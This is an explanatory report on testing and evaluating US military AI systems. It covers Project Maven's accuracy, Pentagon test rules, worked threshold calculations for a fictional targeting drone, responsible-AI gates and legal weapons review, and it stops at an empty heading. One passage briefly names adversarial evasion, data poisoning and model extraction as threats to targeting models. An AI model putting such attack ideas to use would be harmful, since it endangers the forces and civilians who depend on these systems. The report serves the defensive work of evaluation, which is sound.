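# Automated Testing and Evaluation of Military AI Systems

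## What military AI testing is and why AI is harder to test

Armed forces test AI systems to learn how they behave under stated conditions, and evaluate that behaviour against stated criteria. In automated testing, software feeds a model thousands of images or questions, scores the outputs, records the results, and can repeat the run whenever the model changes. Test and evaluation still includes flight trials, field exercises and interviews with users. Most public documents on the subject come from the United States.

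Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI project, began in April 2017. Drones were filming more video than analysts could watch, so the Pentagon wanted software that would mark people, vehicles and other objects in it. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, the team delivered its first models to special operators in Somalia by the end of that year. The operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they got some use out of it. During one live raid, a model marked a person hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had noticed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

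A commander deciding whether to rely on such a model first needs to know its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that the model detects. Suppose a model marks 100 vehicles in an hour of footage, 45 of the marks are correct, and the footage contains 60 vehicles. Its precision is 45 per cent and its recall is 75 per cent. That may be good enough for showing an analyst where to look more closely, but it would be far too inaccurate for choosing targets.

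Both quantities also vary with conditions. Katie Livingstone, in Air Force Times in 2026, cited Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe Maven's current models, but the drop shows why a commander needs results for the local weather and terrain as well as an overall average. The commander would also want to know whether testers examined the version in use, whether operators notice its mistakes, and how an enemy might fool it.

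### Four kinds of system

The difficulties come mostly from machine learning, in which a model learns its procedure from examples instead of developers writing it. Older AI follows rules that people wrote, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats it as "just software", for which standard test methods suffice.

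- Image-recognition models find and label objects in pictures and video, as Maven's first models did.
- Autonomous vehicles and weapons carry out a task without a person controlling each step. Autonomy means handing a task to a machine, and AI is one means of letting the machine do it. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss two American projects: Goalkeeper, a drone that ships can launch, and Whiplash, which turns jet skis into weapons. Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on such drones.
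- Language models produce text in response to written instructions. GenAI.mil, a service of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), gives all personnel access to models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.
- Agents are models that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and often memory. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has started an "Agent Network" with US Indo-Pacific Command, with the first targeting agents due within a year of its launch.

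One product can include several of these. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, combines image recognition with satellite, radar and signals data. Air Force Times reported that in early 2026 the system also used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

Test methods are more mature for some of the four than for others. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, as most image recognisers do. It leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, until procedures for it mature.

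### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing a system, and is meant to find faults and check whether the system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether representative users can carry out their mission with the system under conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange.

The US Air Force tests aircraft in separate developmental and operational stages, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force. An aircraft goes back to the engineers if it fails developmental testing and moves on to operational testing if it passes. If it passes that too, it goes to operational units. Some years later the service declares full operational capability, and testing ends. The study concludes that this sequence worked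 well for some 70 years but fails for AI, because developers keep retraining a model after units have started using it. The Air Force adopted Maven outside this sequence, as an addition to an intelligence system already in use.

A test result applies only to the test article, meaning the exact version and configuration of the model or system that testers examined. With AI, small differences in configuration can matter a good deal. A model compressed to fit a drone's computer may perform differently from the original. Training involves chance, so a second training run on the same data can produce a different model. Testers may not even know that a product contains AI. In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the think tank CNAS warns of "hidden AI" and recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI.

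### Testing the model, the system and its users

Testing a model by itself on stored data is the cheapest kind of testing and the most automated. One company working on Maven cut the time to evaluate a new model from months to hours by running each candidate against test data withheld from the model's developers. The National Academies committee that reported this gain cautioned that such tools check a model's accuracy in isolation, mostly for image recognition, and do not yet cover what happens once the model is part of a larger system.

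A dirty camera lens or new hardware can degrade a model that did well in the laboratory. Other components may pass it bad information or use its outputs in ways its developers did not foresee. The data around the model can also be wrong even when the model works. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times reported that people with knowledge of the preliminary findings had told CNN that US Central Command took the coordinates from outdated intelligence. It also cited former military officials who blamed stale data that people had fed into Maven, not the AI. The Pentagon had given no official explanation when the article appeared. If those accounts are right, measuring an image model's accuracy would not have exposed the fault, but testing the whole chain, including the age of its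 target records, might have.

Testers also have to examine how operators use a system, because operators can trust it too much or too little. The Department of Defense guidebook calls trust calibrated when users' reliance on a system matches its performance. Kraus quotes an officer's description of approving Maven's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An operator could approve everything because the model is excellent or because the operator has stopped checking. Testers can find out which only by observing users, for example by inserting false detections and counting how many they accept. The guidebook recommends assessing training on representative troops and warns against substituting engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews.

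### Why AI strains the usual methods

Military testers were short of time, money and realistic test ranges long before machine learning, and the Department of Defense guidebook states that most problems of realistic testing are not unique to AI. But machine learning makes these problems worse and undermines an assumption of classical test design.

Testers of conventional systems assume that performance changes smoothly between test points. For example, a test team flies an aircraft at a selection of speeds and altitudes, then fits a curve to the results to predict its performance in between. Engineers know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as the abrupt change in an aircraft's behaviour near the speed of sound. A machine-learning model's behaviour also changes abruptly, but no theory predicts where. Nobody specified how the model responds to each input. Its responses emerge from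 parameters that may number in the hundreds of millions and have no straightforward interpretation. Failures can therefore occur anywhere in the range of normal use, including between two test points where the model did well, and fitting a curve through those points makes the model look more predictable than it is. The guidebook recommends measuring typical performance with a planned spread of tests and, separately, worst-case performance with a deliberate search for failures, using each result to choose the next input.

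Performance also depends on the training data. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes an experimental program for recognising missiles. Its first data came from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. When the Air Force switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, but the program still reported 90 per cent confidence. An operator who discarded only the low-confidence detections would probably have kept most of the errors. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, blamed the training data. More varied data would help, but photographs of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than photographs of pedestrians. If the test images are as limited in variety as the training images, a poor model will pass the test.

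Testers also cannot list every condition in advance. Ten factors, such as season, viewing angle and type of camera, with five settings each, already give 5<sup>10</sup> combinations, or nearly ten million, and that excludes anything nobody thought to include. The National Academies committee considered it certain that models in service will encounter conditions absent from their training data. Some cases are ambiguous even to a person. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) imagines a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. Callahan, who works for Scale AI, a company that builds such evaluations, proposes testing against thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes. This would show how often a model errs, but if the trucks look the same, no number of images will teach it to tell them apart,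 so the useful test is whether it flags the uncertainty. The list of conditions is even longer for language models, because users give them tasks for which nobody trained them.

AI models can also change after they are tested. Manson recounts in a conversation with Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models were not suited to snow or tanks, and US forces had companies retrain them overnight. A conventional operational test would have evaluated a model that was no longer in use. Retraining can also make a model worse at something it used to do well, so a good result for the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

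Finally, military AI has to work against an enemy who tries to make it fail. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are under camouflage. Camouflage is an old form of what AI testers call evasion, which means giving a model inputs that lead it to a wrong answer. An adversary might also tamper with the training data (poisoning) or query a model repeatedly to reconstruct sensitive information about it (extraction). An average score over typical conditions will overstate how well a model will perform against a capable opponent, who looks for the conditions in which it does worst.

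### Who does the testing in the United States

The Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, spreads the work over several bodies.

| Body | Main part in testing |
|---|---|
| Contractors | Train the model, run the first tests, and supply data and documentation as their contracts require |
| Programme offices | Manage the purchase, secure testers' access to models and training data, and plan for upkeep after fielding |
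| Service test organisations | Run developmental and operational tests; the operational test agencies reserve test data that developers do not see |
| Developmental test directorate | Reviews the developmental test plans of major programmes and publishes guidance |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Sets operational test policy, oversees tests of major programmes, and gives independent assessments to the Secretary of Defense and Congress |
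| CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office | Issues methods for testing AI and coordinates common test tools |

The Pentagon ordered the CDAO's creation in December 2021 and had the office report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. On 14 August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, a move that the Congressional Research Service, in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), called "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the CDAO's predecessor, thought the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected it to get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. The CDAO, which is charged with spreading AI through the department, now answers to the same under secretary as the directorate that reviews developmental tests. The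 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation remains outside that chain.

The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to the official announcement reported in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows a September executive order that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term does not mark a technical milestone or change existing AI regulations, as Vincent (2026) explains in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The office says its programmes continue, and its earlier test guidance carries the CDAO name. Its redesigned website lists only two officials, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm to Vincent who directs the Maven Smart System.

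## Writing the test strategy and setting the pass criteria

A test strategy is a plan that a programme office and its testers agree on before testing starts. It records what the system is for, how well it must perform, how testers will measure that, and which decisions depend on the results. If the office makes these choices after seeing the results, it can nearly always find a standard that its model meets.

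Suppose an army brigade wants a small unarmed drone whose model marks armoured vehicles in live video. An analyst checks each mark and sends confirmed locations to the artillery. The brigade and its figures are fictional, but the planning steps follow American rules.

### The American rules and whether they still apply

The Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), governs operational testing of the systems the department buys. Manual 5000.101, issued the same day, adds procedures for AI. A companion manual, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), covers the strategy documents. The department's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing is advisory. Weapons with autonomous functions also come under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

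The instruction, both manuals and the guidebook still appear to be in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the instruction and the guidebook, and shows no replacement for either in its entries up to April 2026. An instruction that carries the newer name Department of War still requires testers to follow Instruction 5000.98. However, in January 2026 the department replaced the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, its process for producing formal military requirements, with the Joint Forces Requirement Process. Directive 3000.09 still refers to the old system.

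Directive 3000.09 is due for revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed by the end of September, and the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide. Congress may also write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. Both measures are in a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

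Besides generative AI, Manual 5000.101 excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy by trial and error from rewards. Developers use reinforcement learning for navigation and for controlling robots. Directive 3000.09 and the general instruction would therefore cover a weapon that learned to manoeuvre this way, but the manual that explains how to carry out operational tests of AI would not.

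### Stating the mission and its conditions

Under the Department of Defense instruction, test planning starts alongside the plan for buying the system, early enough for testers to influence the requirements and the contract. Testers base their scenarios on how commanders intend to use the system. They must cover the environments it will operate in, including extreme ones, and the threats it is likely to face during its life. They must also use trained operators.

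For the brigade, "finds armoured vehicles" is too vague to test. A testable requirement would be that the drone finds armoured vehicles in daylight, in autumn and winter, from 300 to 1,000 metres up, over farmland and woodland, against an enemy who uses netting and decoys. That wording includes snow and excludes night, so commanders know not to rely on the drone after dark. Manual 5000.101 also requires test plans to allow for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits. Testers would therefore fly some sorties at dusk and in fog to see whether the model fails obviously or keeps marking vehicles with unjustified confidence.

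The description of a weapon's mission also affects which approvals it needs. The Department of Defense directive requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons, meaning those that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and some supervised systems, such as those that defend bases and crewed ships against objects like incoming missiles. An approved weapon needs a new review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures later change so much that they fall outside the approval. A vague description of the mission makes it hard to tell when that has happened.

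The semi-autonomous exemption depends on how a military intends to use a weapon, even if the weapon can do more. Just Security gives the example of Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still decides whether to strike. A test strategy that covered only this use would leave the independent mode untested, and a commander who later wanted to switch it on would have no evidence of how it performs.

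Unclear definitions also make results hard to score. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation sighted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks and hit one, testers could record either a success or an unintended engagement, depending on how they interpret "specific target group". The test strategy has to specify the interpretation before the trial, because afterwards everyone involved will have an interest in how the result is scored.

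### Listing the decisions

The Department of Defense instruction requires each strategy to include an "integrated decision support key", a plan that matches every decision about buying or fielding the system with the data officials will need and the tests that will supply it. The brigade might have three decisions: whether to pay for further development, whether to let one company use the drone on exercise, and whether to issue it to everyone. Recall on stored video may be enough for the first decision, but the third also requires evidence about analysts, weather and the enemy. The key shows which tests could not change any decision and which decisions have no test planned.

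Directive 3000.09 fixes two of these decisions for autonomous weapons that need senior review. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three officials must approve it again before fielding. At the first approval there may be hardly any weapon to test, so the test strategy is part of what the reviewers judge. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, they must verify that adequate plans exist for testing the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action.

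### Writing claims and setting thresholds

A claim is a statement about the system that a test could show to be false. The guidebook recommends linking measures of the model's performance to measures of the mission's success, and this is also a sensible way to find a threshold. Say the brigade needs to report 70 per cent of the armoured vehicles in view before they move. In earlier exercises, analysts confirmed 90 per cent of correct marks, and 85 per cent of confirmed reports reached the artillery in time. If these rates are independent of one another, the share of vehicles reported in time is

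recall × 0.90 × 0.85

and recall must be at least 0.70 ÷ 0.765, or about 92 per cent. The calculation also shows that the brigade could meet its target with a weaker model if it sped up its reports. Repeating it for the other needs might produce a set of claims like this:

| Claim | Threshold | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks most armoured vehicles in the brigade's area | Recall of at least 92 per cent | Automated run on reserved video |
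| False marks do not swamp the analyst | At most six per flight hour | Automated run on whole flights, including empty ones |
| Analysts notice the model's mistakes | They reject at least 80 per cent of the false marks that testers insert | Trial with the brigade's own analysts |
| Netting and decoys do not defeat the model | Recall of at least 75 per cent against a red team | Field trial |
| The system warns the analyst when the camera fails | A warning within ten seconds in at least 95 per cent of trials | Simulated faults, then live checks |

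The second claim counts false marks per hour because precision, the more familiar measure, would mislead here. A test set might contain 1,000 video clips with a vehicle and 1,000 without. If the model marks 920 of the clips with vehicles and 48 of those without, its precision is 95 per cent. Over the brigade's real area, perhaps one clip in 100 contains a vehicle. In 10,000 such clips, the same model would mark 92 of the 100 with vehicles and about 475 of the 9,900 without. Its precision would be 16 per cent, with five marks in six false. A threshold of 90 per cent precision on the test set would therefore be almost no use for predicting the analysts' workload.

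Measures borrowed from older equipment can be just as unsuitable. Engineers often express a machine's reliability as the average time between failures, but the guidebook points out that software does not wear out and that machine-learning models make errors of unpredictable timing and size. A single average would treat a box drawn slightly too wide and a bus marked as a tank as the same kind of failure. The brigade would do better to count serious errors separately and define in advance what makes an error serious.

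The procedure exists to stop anyone setting thresholds after seeing the results. If the drone's model scored 88 per cent, the programme office might be tempted to announce that 85 was always enough. The brigade may have good reasons to accept 88. The drone would then report about 67 per cent of vehicles in time instead of 70, and a commander might accept that in order to have it this winter. But accepting 88 lowers the requirement, and the record should show who made that decision and why. Choosing among measures after seeing the results is harder to spot. Suppose a poor model has a one-in-ten chance of passing any single measure by luck. If an office tries eight independent measures and reports the best, the chance of at least one lucky pass is 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 57 per cent.

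Some official requirements set no numerical threshold. Directive 3000.09 requires testing, training and doctrine together to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. They must also show that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator, and that failures are unlikely and limited in their effects. The directive does not define sufficient confidence. It assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee standards for realistic tests. The time and area requirement is the easiest to turn into a testable claim, since testers can set a boundary, send the weapon towards it and count how often it stops.

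Human judgment is harder to define. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the United States deliberately left the phrase open because, it said, the right level varies with the situation. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes similar wording from Britain and NATO. The 13 November 2024 version of Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 refers to "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

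These differences in wording could lead to different tests. Oversight ordinarily suggests that someone is watching the system and can step in, so a British tester might measure how quickly an operator notices and stops a mistake. A commander could arguably exercise judgment entirely before launch, by choosing the area and type of target, so an American tester might examine what the commander knew about the weapon's limits. Clear responsibility depends mostly on records and orders. The Senate committee's draft would make the American standard more concrete. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. Testers could quantify most of these requirements, for example by measuring the share of trials in which an order to abort takes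 effect before impact.

### Matching each claim to a method

The Department of Defense manual tells operational testers to automate as much of their testing as possible. It also names software engineering techniques that suit different claims. Combinatorial testing systematically tries combinations of settings, for example snow with a low sun and a tilted camera. In fuzz testing, a program generates random and unexpected inputs, which is an easy way to find crashes. Differential testing compares the outputs of similar models and treats disagreement as a sign that one of them is wrong. It is useful when nobody has labelled the video, but it misses any mistake that both models make.

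Typical and worst-case performance need separate tests. The brigade could estimate the model's average recall from reserved video, but it would need a red team looking for weak points to learn how badly netting can hurt the model. Many automated tools for such searches are designed for testers who already have an accredited simulation, meaning one that officials have approved for the purpose. If the brigade has none, it must build one or rely on field trials. For some models, mathematicians can also prove a limit on the worst error, using techniques called formal methods, but the proof holds only for the inputs it covers. For example, a proof that a slight change in brightness never makes a tank disappear from the results may not cover a tank under a net.

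The manual assigns rare and dangerous conditions to simulation and requires a separate plan for evaluating how people and the system work together. In the brigade's trial, the analysts should work at a realistic pace.

### Securing access, people and time

Months before the first test, the programme office can sign a contract that leaves testers unable to check a claim. Under the Department of Defense manual, operational testers advise on contracts so that they can obtain the training and validation data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, details of the training method, and access to the developer's computing environment. Programme managers must also ensure that the government has the necessary rights to the data.

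Suppose the contract lets the drone's supplier withhold its training footage as a trade secret. The brigade's testers can still run the model on their own video and calculate recall. But they can't calculate how far the test data differs from the training data, which the manual gives as an example of a measure for judging whether testing is adequate. They also can't rule out that the supplier trained the model on some of the test footage, in which case a high score may reflect memorization. If the supplier also withholds the trained parameters, the testers can't use formal methods or some of the most efficient ways to search for failures.

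Documents from the supplier only partly fill the gap. The manual requires a test strategy to include model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and measured performance, and data cards, which explain where the data came from and how the developers processed it. The cards help testers decide where to look for problems, but they are the developer's own account, so testers need enough access to check them. If the contract denies that access, the strategy should limit its claims to what testers can observe from outside.

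The strategy also has to allocate staff, computers and time. The test team needs experts in AI, and the Department of Defense instruction directs planners to allow time to correct faults and verify the corrections before the next decision. If the brigade's last trial reveals a serious fault a week before the decision to field the drone, the brigade will have to either accept a delay or rely on an untested repair.

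The oversight offices are short of resources too. The latest Pentagon budget request would cut funding for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, while the Senate draft would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, which found that AI projects do not always follow the department's own guidelines closely. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a programme has followed the manuals.

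### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured set of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument linking the two. The Department of Defense manual comes close to calling for one when it directs operational testers to define the range of conditions, collect evidence, and "develop the rationale for system performance across the full space". Writing out the argument is useful because a case with good evidence can still have a flawed argument.

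The brigade's first claim is that the model marks at least 92 per cent of armoured vehicles in the brigade's area in autumn and winter. As evidence, the testers have reserved video that the developers have not seen, containing 5,000 vehicles. Two people checked every label. The testers ran the exact version that the brigade will receive, and it marked 4,640 of the vehicles, or 92.8 per cent. The argument is that the video represents the brigade's area, so the model will perform about as well there.

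Now suppose that 4,000 of those vehicles stood on open farmland, where the drone is easy to fly and filming is cheap, and 1,000 stood in woodland. The model found 98 per cent of the first group and 72 per cent of the second:

0.80 × 98 + 0.20 × 72 = 92.8 per cent

Enemy crews, however, park under trees when they can. If 60 per cent of the vehicles in the brigade's area are in woodland, the expected recall is

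0.40 × 98 + 0.60 × 72 = 82.4 per cent

The claim is false even though every piece of evidence for it is sound. The brigade would report about 63 per cent of vehicles in time, short of the 70 per cent it needs. Sampling another 5,000 vehicles in the same proportions would not help, because it would only make the testers more certain of a figure based on the wrong mix of terrain.

The brigade could send the model back for more training on woodland scenes. It could also limit the claim to open farmland, where the evidence is strong, and tell commanders that the drone misses more than a quarter of the vehicles under trees. The testers could have found the problem before flying any sorties by asking someone outside the programme to look for ways the claim could be wrong even if all the evidence were correct.

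## Turning responsible-AI principles into tests

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which cover combat and non-combat systems alike. CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* gives the full wording. In brief:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
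- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and its development, and auditors can check its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: a system does its intended job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

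Testers can't score these principles as written. For example, a developer who held one meeting about bias could claim to have taken "deliberate steps". The CDAO wanted testers to treat responsible AI like any performance or safety requirement, but its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) warned that there would be no "magic" numbers to set requirements against. Each programme therefore has to work out its own numbers from its mission and combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case.

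### The toolkit and its risk guide

The CDAO announced the toolkit, which is voluntary to use, on 14 November 2023. It is a website with a long series of questions for project teams and a list of more than 70 software tools, most of them open-source.

The questions form the SHIELD assessment, named for the initials of its six steps. A team first sets foundations. It lists the relevant laws and policies, works out what could go wrong, and writes each problem as a short "statement of concern" with an estimated likelihood and impact. The team for the brigade's drone might write, "The model may mark tractors as armoured vehicles at dusk." The team then hones operationalizations, which means choosing how to measure each concern and what counts as success or failure. Next it improves the system, evaluates it, and logs the results. The last step, detecting problems through continuous monitoring,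 lasts as long as the system is in use.

Some questions are labeled "GATE", and a team should settle these before moving to the next stage of development. The toolkit leaves the thresholds to project teams, on the grounds that they know their own field best. By September 2025, there was also a "Rapid Deployment Toolkit" that shows only the most essential questions, according to a presentation by Johnson (2025), the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI.

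CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR) helps a team rank its concerns. The team sorts risks into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors, then scores each risk on a grid of probability and consequence. In the guide's example, a team reduces the probability of a risk with extreme consequences from likely to very unlikely, which lowers its score from 12 to 4. Risk can also pass between systems. If one system has a social risk score of 7 and a second depends on it at a strength of 30 per cent, the second system's social score rises by 2.1. The guide recommends dealing with data first, because bad labels undermine everything built on them.

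The scores are better for ranking risks than for deciding whether to accept them. "Very unlikely" covers any probability up to about 20 per cent, so an extreme event with a one-in-five chance gets the same score of 4 as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Under one of the guide's sample rules, a system is acceptable if every risk scores below 6, each factor totals below 30, and there is zero risk of human or environmental harm. Both events would score below 6, but no targeting aid could have zero risk of harm. The guide states that its questions are not go/no-go criteria, so a go/no-go decision needs a separate, measurable threshold.

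### From a principle to a gate

The last part of "governable" is the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves. For the brigade's drone, a specific claim would be that the analyst can switch off the model when it starts marking the wrong things, before many false locations reach the artillery.

Testers measure the time from the start of the fault to the last mark on the analyst's screen. If they started timing when the analyst reached for the switch, they would test only the switch and miss the time the analyst takes to notice a problem, which may be much longer.

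The threshold should come from the harm that a delay causes. Suppose a faulty model produces 12 false marks a minute. The brigade's test strategy requires analysts to reject at least 80 per cent of false marks, so they may confirm up to 20 per cent:

12 × 0.20 = 2.4 false locations a minute

If the brigade will tolerate an average of one false location per fault, the analyst has 1 ÷ 2.4 minutes, or 25 seconds. The brigade might require the analyst to meet that limit in 95 per cent of trials.

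The percentage matters because an average can hide the worst cases. Say testers run 40 trials. In 34, the analysts take nine seconds, but in the other six they are talking on the radio and take 75 seconds. The average is about 19 seconds, well inside the limit, yet only 85 per cent of trials meet it. At the gate, the version goes back to the engineers, who might add an alarm that sounds when the number of marks jumps. The pipeline can check part of this claim on every new build by sending the "off" command and timing how long the marks take to stop, but testing how quickly analysts notice the problem requires trials with analysts.

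The evidence record should contain the version of the model and display, the faults that testers introduced, every timing, and the date the brigade set the threshold, to show that it came before the results. Someone must also be accountable for the claim. For each question, the toolkit distinguishes the people who do the work from the person accountable for it and those who only advise or need to know. For the drone, the brigade's intelligence chief could be responsible for the 25-second limit and the test lead for the measurement, so that the person under pressure to finish testing can't relax the limit alone.

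The same method produces at least one claim for each principle:

| Principle | Claim about the drone | Threshold | If a version misses it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | An analyst confirms each location before the artillery receives it | Logged confirmation for 100 per cent of locations | The pipeline blocks it | Artillery liaison officer |
| Equitable | Civilians in one district do not face far more false marks than those in another | The highest district rate is at most 1.5 times the lowest | The owner reviews it | Operations officer |
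| Traceable | Investigators can reconstruct any mark | 99 per cent of sampled marks link to a video frame, model version and data record | The pipeline blocks it | Data manager |
| Reliable | The model works in all the declared terrain | Recall of at least 85 per cent in each type | The pipeline blocks it | Test lead |
| Governable | An analyst can stop a faulty model | Within 25 seconds in 95 per cent of trials | It returns to the engineers | Intelligence chief |

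The "reliable" gate would have stopped the model that did well on average but missed more than a quarter of the vehicles in woodland.

"Governable" needs more than one claim, because it also covers detecting unintended consequences. For object detection, the toolkit suggests tools that estimate the model's uncertainty or recognise inputs unlike its training data. The brigade could mix night and fog footage into a test and require a warning on 90 per cent of that footage. It would also have to limit warnings on ordinary footage, because otherwise a model that always gave a warning would pass.

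"Equitable" is harder, because a team must choose what to equalise. One of the SHIELD questions in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* is which definition of fairness suits the project. Suppose the drone's model marks 92 per cent of armoured vehicles and 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as armoured in each of two districts. In the first, one vehicle in ten is armoured, and 84 per cent of marks are correct. In the second, one vehicle in 100 is armoured, and only 32 per cent of marks are correct. The error rates are equal, but an analyst who trusts a mark in the second district is far more likely to send the artillery a civilian's location. No imperfect model can equalise both the error rates and the share of correct marks when the share of armoured vehicles differs between districts. The brigade could keep equal error rates as its gate and also require a second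 look at every mark in the second district.

### What a pipeline can check and what needs judgment

Whenever the model changes, software can calculate recall and count false marks for each terrain or district. It can check calibration, for example whether about 90 per cent of the marks the model makes with 90 per cent confidence are correct. It can also search for gaps in the logs and confirm that each data record has an entry for the source of the footage, but a person has to check whether the entry is true.

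Data can measure only part of accountability. A log records who pressed "confirm", but not whether that person had the time, information and authority to refuse. An analyst who accepted every mark without looking would pass the "responsible" gate in the table with a perfect score. The brigade therefore also needs the inserted false marks, and someone to ask the analysts what happens when they reject a mark.

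Proportionality is harder to test automatically. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. Testing can provide some of the information the commander needs, such as how often the model mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle. But the military advantage depends on the state of the battle at that moment, so nobody can label test images with the right answer in advance.

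### How a legal weapons review uses test results

Many armed forces formally review whether a weapon is lawful before they field it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but requires legal reviews under its own policy. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a further one before fielding.

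A reviewing lawyer asks whether any specific rule bans the weapon, whether it is of a kind that causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. For an AI system, test results matter most to the last question, because a weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target. For the drone, the lawyer would care more about how often, and in what conditions, the model marks civilian vehicles than about recall, since missing a tank is rarely unlawful.

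The law sets no maximum error rate, so the lawyer has to judge whether a force could lawfully use the system as intended, perhaps by comparing the model's errors with those of trained observers. The lawyer can attach conditions to an approval, for example that the brigade uses the drone only by day and over farmland, and that an analyst confirms every mark. Engineers can turn some of those conditions into software limits, and testers can check that the limits hold. If retraining doubles the rate of false marks on civilian vehicles, the lawyer needs to review the system again, because the approval was based on the old rate.

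Lawyers disagree on whether software that only advises people counts as a weapon or a means of warfare. The brigade would be wise to have its unarmed drone reviewed anyway, since the artillery acts on the drone's output. Even after a favourable review, the commander would still have to decide whether each attack is lawful.

### What the GAO found in practice

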